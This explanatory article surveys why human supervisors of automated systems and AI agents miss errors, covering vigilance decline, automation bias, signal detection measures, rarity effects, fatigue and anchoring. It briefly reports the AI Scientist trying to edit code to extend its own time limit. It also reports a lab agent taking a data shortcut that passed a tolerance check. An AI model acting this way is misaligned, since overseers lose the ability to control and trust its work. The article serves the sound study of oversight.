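# Human failings in the supervision of automated systems: bias, fatigue, groupthink and conflicts of interest

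## What a human supervisor does and how success is measured

A human supervisor of an automated system is anyone responsible for noticing and correcting its errors, whether or not that is the person's main job. Research on this work goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators missed more signals the longer they sat at the screen, as Gawron recounts in *The Watching* (2019). Pilots, factory inspectors and doctors later took on similar duties, and by 2026 so had the users of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A programmer who uses a coding agent to write and run software, for example, is its supervisor. Supervisors do this work imperfectly, in ways that are partly predictable. Their attention lapses, they get tired, they trust the system more than the evidence justifies, they talk one another into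 agreement, and some stand to gain from judging the system favourably.

Human supervisors are needed because testing before release cannot foresee every action of a flexible system. A conventional program follows steps written in advance, while an agent starts from a goal, makes its own plan and revises it as it encounters files, tools and error messages. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its testers had put a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the run. The testers caught that shortcut, but nobody can list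 all such shortcuts in advance. Passi and Singh expect better agents to fail less often but never to stop failing. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee because its user grows complacent.

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve the outcome (EDPS, 2025). In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and co-authors. The overseer must have the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. Fatigue weakens self-control and a conflict of interest weakens motivation, so a supervisor with full authority and information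 can still fail.

### The tasks

Supervision covers at least six tasks, and one person may do several of them in an afternoon.

| Task | With a coding agent | In an older field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching | A programmer follows the running log and sees the agent repeat a failed step | A radar operator scans a screen for a faint echo |
| Checking | A biologist goes through a finished analysis before using the result | An inspector examines parts at the end of a production line |
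| Approving | The agent halts before deleting files, and the programmer answers yes or no | A judge accepts or overrides an algorithm's recommendation on bail |
| Taking over | The programmer stops a faulty change halfway and repairs the code by hand | A pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the aircraft |
| Conferring | Two engineers discuss whether to accept the agent's change | Two pilots compare readings before acting on a warning |
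| Judging whether a system may be used | A team runs the agent on trial tasks before the company adopts it | An aviation authority examines a new flight system before airlines may fly with it |

Watching is often not the easiest of these tasks, though it sounds like it. Passi and Singh describe a trial of Magentic-One, a set of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and to follow them a user would have had to read 7,230 words.

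Supervisors who check work after the event don't have to react immediately, but they still have as much to check. Faas and colleagues gave specialists in computer science and psychology 82 AI-graded student answers and 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A correct-looking result can also hide a bad procedure. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The right method was to average each fly's speed and then average across flies, but the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. By luck, that fly was close to the group mean, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps. The team was deciding what agents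 can be trusted to do in a laboratory, so the error would have made the agent look more reliable than it was, as well as spoiling one analysis.

When a supervisor has to approve an action, nothing happens until they answer. Taking over is rarer and harder, because it requires skills that the supervisor gets little chance to practise while the automation is doing the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies" of automation. Supervisors can also confer with another person, as participants in the grading workshops asked to do, but two people can miss the same thing. Gawron cites an analysis of mid-air collisions that found lapses of vigilance in both the pilots and the air traffic controllers.

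### Omission, commission and wrongful overruling

Aviation researchers divide the errors of people who rely on machines into two kinds. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid's directive or warning without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. Both can arise from automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves.

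Skitka's group counted missed events and wrongly followed advice in a simulated flight task. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and reported positions on a map. Half had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response, and the experimenters told them that the aid was fallible but the gauges were always right. On six of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Over all 100 events, the aided group still did better, with about 89 correct responses to 84, but its errors were concentrated in the events where the aid failed.

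The same pattern appears in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe for nine simulated patients, each with one dangerous item on the medication list. Without alerts, the students overlooked the dangerous item in 49% of cases. When the software failed to flag it and flagged a safe medicine instead, they overlooked the dangerous item in 78% of cases and withheld the safe medicine in 64%. The participants were students using a mock-up, so the exact rates may not hold for experienced doctors.

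A supervisor can also overrule a machine that is right. When alerts were correct, Lyell's students still overrode them and made the error they warned of in 8.3% of cases. The best-known instance is the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. A Tupolev's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, but they had already begun to descend on a controller's late order and kept descending. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* cites the European air traffic agency's rule that such instructions take priority over nearly everything else.

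Wrongful overruling is common outside emergencies too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. According to the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Rewarding overrides would have led most of the judges to make more mistakes, but a ban would have stopped the 10% from improving on the algorithm.

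### Signal detection theory

A fair measure of supervision has to count both missed faults and needless objections. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, counts both and applies wherever someone must sort cases into two classes on imperfect evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it as a framework for overseers of AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They extended it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, which can be identified only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness.

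For example, an agent might perform 1,000 actions a day, one of them harmful on average. The base rate (the share of all actions that are harmful) is then 0.1%. A reviewer looks at each action and either objects or lets it pass. The reviewer objects to 50% of the harmful actions (the catch rate) and 1% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). These rates give the following results for an average day.

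| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer lets it pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action is harmful | Hit: 0.5 | Miss: 0.5 |
| Action is sound | False alarm: about 10 | Correct rejection: about 989 |

The reviewer flags about ten actions a day, and roughly one flag in twenty is correct. Omission and commission errors both count as misses, because in both the supervisor fails to correct the machine, whether it missed a needed warning or gave a wrong instruction. Overruling a machine that was right counts as a false alarm.

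The theory assumes that every action leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Sound actions mostly arouse little and harmful ones more, but the two overlap: a routine command can look alarming, and a destructive one can look routine. Picture two bell curves of equal width on a scale of suspicion, with the harmful actions further to the right. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion exceeds some level, the criterion. The catch rate is the part of the harmful curve beyond that level, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve beyond it. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

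d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z (NORM.S.INV in Excel) converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(1%) is −2.33. For the reviewer above, d′ is 0 − (−2.33), or about 2.3, and c is half of 2.33, or about 1.2.

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. At zero the reviewer cannot tell harmful from sound at all. The criterion, c, shows how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting, measured from the point midway between the curves. A positive value means reluctance to object and a negative one means readiness. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prints the formula for c without its minus sign, which would turn a reluctant reviewer into an eager one.)

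Simple accuracy mixes the two up. The encyclopedia compares a person with a catch rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% with another whose rates are 98% and 50%. On equal numbers of both kinds of case, they score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d′ of 2. The second person is just readier to say yes. The distinction matters for the remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe how radiologists in the 1940s were alarmed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because they had different criteria, so radiologists were instructed to go through all images with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold. More training in anatomy would not have addressed the difference in criteria. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws the same distinction for reviewers of AI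 recommendations, since a long record of the machine's steps might make errors harder to spot (a lower d′) or make the reviewer readier to reject everything (a lower c). Its reviewers are language models, so its results are not evidence about people.

The bell curves are a simplification. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal widths particularly suspect, and where it fails, d′ changes with the criterion. Gawron reports that the psychologist Donald Broadbent doubted people can place varied evidence on a single scale. An agent's thousand actions may include file edits, web searches and payments. A reviewer may be good at spotting problems in payments but miss those in file edits, and a single d′ averages over that difference.

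### How readily a reviewer should object

The best criterion depends on how rare faults are and on what each outcome is worth. Gawron gives the standard formula, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check AI-assisted work (they are developing a commercial test of that skill):

β* = [P(sound) ÷ P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

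β* is a threshold on the strength of the evidence. At a β* of 15, the reviewer should object only if the action looks at least fifteen times likelier to come from the harmful group than from the sound one. If all the values and costs are equal, the second bracket is 1 and β* is simply the odds against a fault, here 999. With curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of β equals c times d′, so the best c is ln β* divided by d′. The table keeps the reviewer's d′ at 2.3 and varies only how much the harmful cases matter, that is, the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss, relative to the corresponding sum for sound actions.

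| Relative weight of harmful cases | Best c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.5% | 0.002% | One every 19 days | Two in three |
| 67 | 1.2 | 50% | 1% | About 10 a day | One in 21 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 88% | 12% | About 123 a day | One in 140 |

If missing a harmful action and stopping a sound one count as equally bad, a rational reviewer objects about once in three weeks and lets 27 of every 28 harmful actions through. The reviewer objects so rarely, which can look like negligence, because sound actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1 and nearly every action that looks alarming is sound. Few organisations would consider a needless pause as bad as a deleted database. The reviewer in the example has the right criterion if an error on a harmful action counts about 67 times as much as an error on a sound one.

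A reviewer's behaviour depends on how serious each kind of error seems to them, and the employer may see it differently. A reviewer who hears a complaint about every delay and never learns of the harm they missed has good private reasons to drift towards the top row. Instructions and incentives can push the criterion back down, but raising the catch rate from 50% to 88% this way multiplies the number of flags by twelve. Catching more without the extra flags requires a higher d′, which means better evidence about each action, more time to look at it, or a more knowledgeable reviewer.

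A high approval rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is catching harmful actions. A perfect reviewer of these 1,000 actions would approve 99.9% of them. The reviewer in the example approves about 99%, but so would someone who flagged ten actions a day at random, and that person would catch only one harmful action in a hundred. Someone who approved every action without reading it would be correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 99% for the reviewer in the example.

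Telling these people apart requires testing them on both harmful and harmless actions, with the correct answers known. The encyclopedia describes testing only one kind as a surprisingly common mistake in research, and Peh and colleagues point out that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. Ordinary records do not identify which actions were harmful. After a month, the example reviewer has caught about 15 of 30 harmful actions, and the log of objections contains those 15 along with about 300 false alarms. The other 15 are among nearly 30,000 approvals. Even if an investigator found all of them, a sample of 30 would only narrow the estimated catch rate to between about a third and two thirds.

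## Watching for rare failures: lapsing attention, tiredness and complacency

The reviewer in the worked example stopped half of the harmful actions at any time of day. A real supervisor's catch rate varies with how long they have been watching, how rare the faults are, how well they have slept and what else they have to do at the same time.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the effect of time on watch in the 1940s, at the request of the Royal Air Force. Its radar observers were missing German submarines in the Bay of Biscay, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler task, the Clock Test. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the set-up. A pointer moved round a blank white face one step a second, and 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, it skipped a step. Observers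 had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

Observers on the long watch caught about 84% of the skips in the first half-hour and 74% in the second, and slowly got worse after that. Later experiments with other tasks found a similar decline, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. This decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes after the start, and at least half of it comes in the first 15 minutes.

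A half-hour's rest restored performance completely, and a telephone call restored it for a time. Mackworth told one group to expect instructions by phone, and after an hour they got one message urging them to try harder. Their detection rate then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Another group was told that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and to expect more signals from then on. That warning had no effect, so the interruption may have helped the first group more than the encouragement did.

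### Why detection falls

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that sustained watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. Another is that the task is so repetitive that the watcher gets bored and their attention wanders. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested the two explanations against each other. In the study, 64 students inspected images of electronic parts for 50 minutes. A part appeared every three seconds, and one in 20 was defective. Half of the students pressed a key for each defective part. The others pressed it for each good part and held back for defective ones, a routine meant to lull them into inattention.

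Catch rates fell in both groups, though less in the lulled group. If boredom were the cause, the lulled students should have found the work undemanding, but both groups rated it as equally heavy, and far heavier than sorting cards. These ratings count against watchers simply ceasing to make an effort, but they don't rule out wandering attention. Both groups also reported less engagement than the card sorters, and it can be hard work to keep bringing one's attention back to a task.

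A third account is that watchers can still tell faults from sound items as well as before, but need stronger evidence before they report a fault. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes how this may happen. People start a watch expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. The psychologist A. Craig found support for this in the results of 30 published studies.

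Raja Parasuraman (1979) studied when sensitivity falls and when only the criterion changes. He had people listen for signals in three 15-minute blocks. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from that burst alone. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than the usual one, which they had to remember. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. In all four combinations, listeners caught fewer signals and raised fewer false alarms as time passed, as happens when a criterion becomes stricter. Sensitivity fell only when listeners had to compare from memory and the sounds came at the faster rate. A programmer who watches an agent's log scroll past, judging each command against a remembered idea of what is normal, is closer to that combination than to the others. Parasuraman's listeners were judging tones, however, and the result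 may not apply to commands.

Later studies disagreed about how much sensitivity declines. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, typically by about half a standard deviation. Thomson and colleagues (2016) replied that much of this loss could be an artefact, because false alarms in many modern experiments are too rare to measure. Suppose a watcher has a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and sees 500 sound items per half-hour. If the response criterion (c) rises from 1.5 to 2, the catch rate drops from 50% to 31% and the expected number of false alarms from 0.7 to 0.1. In both cases, the experimenter will usually record one false alarm or none. The false-alarm rate then appears unchanged while the catch rate has fallen, so the formula gives a d′ that is 0.5 lower, even though the watcher's real sensitivity hasn't changed.

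Thomson's group also ran an experiment in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals. Some people's lists also included names of other creatures, which tempted them into false alarms. When only the four-legged animals and the tempting words were counted, people became more reluctant to respond but could still tell the two apart as well as before. Other researchers have disputed the argument, and *The vigilance decrement* faults it for ignoring large parts of the literature. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that can separate the possible causes, and found a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which the person did not respond however strong the signal was. The stricter criterion is the best-supported of the three and the one that instructions and incentives can most plausibly change, since they can't help while a person isn't looking.

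### Complacency

People in these experiments had no automated help with monitoring. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments, with 40 people, that added it. Participants used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at a high or a low level, through four 30-minute sessions. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

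After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of the failures, compared with about four in five for people whose routine kept changing. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This shows that they could see the failures, but when they had other work to do, they stopped looking often enough at something that had behaved the same way for 20 minutes.

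Missing a failure is a sign of complacency only if the supervisor checked less often than the system's reliability and the stakes warranted. A person with three jobs has to neglect something, and may miss a failure even when dividing their attention sensibly. An employer who gives a supervisor other work raises that risk, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

Automated systems in use today may go days without a serious failure, so experiments with many failures an hour are an imperfect guide to monitoring them. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session, so nobody could learn from an earlier miss. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

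Supervisors who do catch a problem may take longer to spot it. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours. The display imitated a future, highly automated control system, with 16 targets always on the screen and ten signals to detect each half-hour. People took longer to notice the signals as the session went on. A delay of seconds hardly matters to someone reviewing a finished document, but it can be too long for someone who has to stop an agent before it deletes a folder. Supervisors can also catch fewer problems over a long run of permission prompts, even though they have to answer each one.

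### The effect of rarity

People are more likely to miss faults that are rare, even when they are rested and have no time limit. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

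When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that as targets become rarer, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to answer that nothing is there. Some of the misses come from haste. In some laboratory searches, people caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

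The effect also appears in experts doing their ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they arrived so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, in which half of the cases were cancers.

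| | Cancers in about 1% of cases (clinic) | Cancers in 50% of cases (laboratory) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Cancers were more common in the laboratory, and the radiologists also knew that session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that knowing this should, if anything, have made them less careful there, because no patient was waiting for the result. In the pooled figures, c was about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to flag an image when cancers were rare. The clinic also had a lower d′, 1.4 against 1.8, but this difference is harder to interpret because the clinic figures combine 14 people with different habits and the laboratory figures only six.

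Knowing that the target matters doesn't help much either. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe writes that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over this part of their behaviour. Extrapolating from this one study, he suggests that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

A supervisor who sees many faults can still miss the rare kinds. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, correcting an agent's small coding errors all day may not prepare a supervisor to notice the rare occasion when it sends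 customer data to the wrong address.

Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one raised the catch rate for rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether each answer was right, but it also raised false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a similar test in which airport screeners searched five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners caught more of them in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. These results are one argument for planting known faults in a supervisor's work.

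Feedback can also make matters worse. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them, but only if they were told after every answer whether they had been right. This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Many supervisors get similar feedback whenever the system keeps running and nothing breaks. In another of the experiments, on mammograms, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report abnormalities too readily.

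### Sleep loss and night work

A tired supervisor can fail in the first minutes of a watch. The standard test of how tiredness affects attention is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a person presses a key as soon as a timer starts. A response slower than half a second usually counts as a lapse. The test lasts ten minutes or less, and *The vigilance decrement* reports that even three-minute versions detect the effect of losing a whole night's sleep or about four hours of it. Shorter watches therefore limit the decline in attention over a long watch but do little for someone who arrives exhausted.

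Some of the best figures on tiredness come from hospitals, because doctors in training have traditionally worked through the night. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2004) compared a traditional schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more with one that had no such shifts and fewer weekly hours. Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one. In a companion study of 20 interns, Lockley and colleagues recorded eye movements to detect lapses of attention at night. The shorter schedule cut these lapses from 0.69 to 0.33 an hour.

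Shorter shifts did not reduce errors everywhere. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison in six children's intensive care units and found 97 errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without long shifts, compared with 79 on the schedule with them. Doctors on the shorter schedule looked after nearly nine patients each on average, instead of seven. After adjusting for the number of patients per doctor, the shorter schedule no longer looked harmful. An organisation that shortens shifts without hiring more staff can therefore overload its supervisors even as it makes them less tired.

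The findings concern doctors who treat patients, which involves far more than watching. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites research on work closer to a supervisor's job. In that research, radiologists took longer over images and made less accurate diagnoses after overnight shifts, and sailors who slept badly had more lapses of attention over several days at sea.

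### Hard limits or poor conditions

Sharpe and colleagues go further than most of the field in arguing that biology may limit how long anyone can watch well, and that employers should redesign monitoring jobs instead of trying to train or motivate people to overcome that limit. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work, which found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes. Experience reduced the decline among lifeguards but did not eliminate it. Even experienced meditators, who practise controlling their attention, eventually do worse on objective tests.

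Sceptics reply that laboratory experiments exaggerate the problem. The watch in an experiment is usually dull, unbroken and done by students, while a working controller moves about, talks to colleagues, and knows from experience where trouble tends to start. Some experiments support them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a series by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, with little or no decline in performance. Fisk and Schneider found no decline on tasks that people had practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic. But the people in Adams's experiments missed many signals throughout, so their performance was steady but poor. In an experiment by Jerison, people watched three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal.

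Sharpe and colleagues concede that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, and they describe the hard limit as an open question. Their evidence that time on task explains most of the variation in performance is weaker than it looks. They cite effect sizes in the review that often exceed 0.70 on a measure called partial eta squared, but this measure leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes, such as stable differences between people, so it does not give time's share of the whole. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to reconcile with a strict limit, because hearing a voice should not help a person who has reached one. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil also reduce the decrement, though they don't abolish it.

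The evidence supports a decline in attention that is common, often early, and sensitive to working conditions. When drawing up a rota, this calls for much the same precautions as a hard limit on attention would, but it leaves more room for improving the task itself. It also means that a decline measured in students at a screen is a poor estimate of how much an experienced controller will miss.

### The Uber test-car crash

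On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. An operator sat behind the wheel to catch such errors, but she had spent about a third of the trip looking down, mostly at her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact.

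The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and lacking adequate measures against complacency. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. It then removed the second person and gave the remaining operator both jobs. The NTSB judged that this increased the demands on that operator and removed a safeguard against complacency. Cameras inside the cars recorded where operators were looking, but managers rarely checked the footage.

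The crash is not a pure case of the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's observers had nothing else to look at, whereas this operator chose to look at a phone, against company rules. But it is predictable that someone will turn to a phone while monitoring a car that rarely needs intervention, and the company had designed that monitoring job. No one can know whether a second person would have prevented this death, but a colleague in the next seat would at least have made it harder to watch a phone unnoticed.

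### Length of watch, breaks, rotation and varied duties

Sharpe and colleagues point out that there is no agreed maximum for continuous monitoring. The way performance declines over time suggests a limit of 20 to 30 minutes when watching steadily for rare signals, and less when the signals are faint or the stream is fast. Even this is a compromise, since much of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. Shortening the watch also doesn't make the signals any less rare.

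Breaks have the most direct evidence. Mackworth's half-hour of rest brought full recovery, but much shorter pauses also help. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which people watched a clock-like dial while answering occasional flashes of light. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses were much smaller. An employer could try this right away at little cost, provided that something else monitors the screen during the pause or the system can wait. These are old laboratory results, though, and they don't show the best interval for a control room.

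Rotation extends the same idea by giving the watch to a fresh person. Sharpe and colleagues recommend it but also list it among the measures that researchers still need to compare in realistic trials. Someone who moves from one screen to another may not be resting. The incoming person also has to learn what the system has been doing and what it will do next, so every handover reduces situation awareness somewhat.

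The evidence on varied duties is mixed, because other tasks can relieve boredom but can also distract the supervisor from the machine. Doing the automated task by hand for a while seems to help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiments. Midway through, some participants monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. They caught more of the later failures than people whose automation had run throughout. A programmer supervising a coding agent might similarly write every tenth change personally, though nobody has shown that this works. Adding unrelated work is riskier, as the 1993 experiments showed.

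## Checking the machine's answers and finished work

A supervisor who checks finished work sees the machine's answer from the start, and seeing it changes how people judge the case. Automation bias tends to build up in steps that the supervisor may not notice. The job can still seem easier than watching for rare failures, because the faults don't disappear while the supervisor looks for them.

A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion of "pneumonia" before the patient's notes is likely to ask whether pneumonia fits, instead of asking what could be wrong. The suggestion becomes a starting point from which people usually move too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The wording can add to this. A colleague who is unsure often sounds unsure, but a language model's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls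 it plausible that fluent wording makes automation bias more likely, though it found no study that tested this directly.

Once an answer seems good enough, people stop looking for evidence against it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice became less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. People who do look for contrary evidence may explain it away or fail to grasp what it means.

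Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The AI product did not exist and many of the suggestions were wrong, so these rates may not hold in a real clinic.

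### From cockpit tasks to doctors' cases

Research on automation bias began with cockpit-style tasks like the flight simulation described earlier, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Nearly a quarter of the students with the automated aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

These students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They expected nearly one instruction in five to be wrong, so they had good reason to look at the reliable gauge on the same screen. General doubts about a machine evidently don't guarantee that people will check a particular instruction. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation doesn't show which came first.

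Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with language models in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using these models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

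Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the three with errors was about 23 points.

The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap was harm from the flawed advice. If unaided doctors would also have scored 73%, the doctors with flawed advice did no worse than they would have alone and only missed the help that the others received. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors without removing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy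 significantly below the baseline.

### How much harm a wrong answer does

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, and each experiment included unaided work. The puzzles used, seven in all, each had an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

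In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they used that answer 79.8% of the time.

That figure overstates the harm. It covers only the puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot, and people who ask may be less sure of their own answer or more trusting of the chatbot. Its wrong answer was also the one that many people reach by themselves. Someone who thinks "10 cents", asks the chatbot and reads "10 cents" counts as having followed it, but would probably have been wrong anyway.

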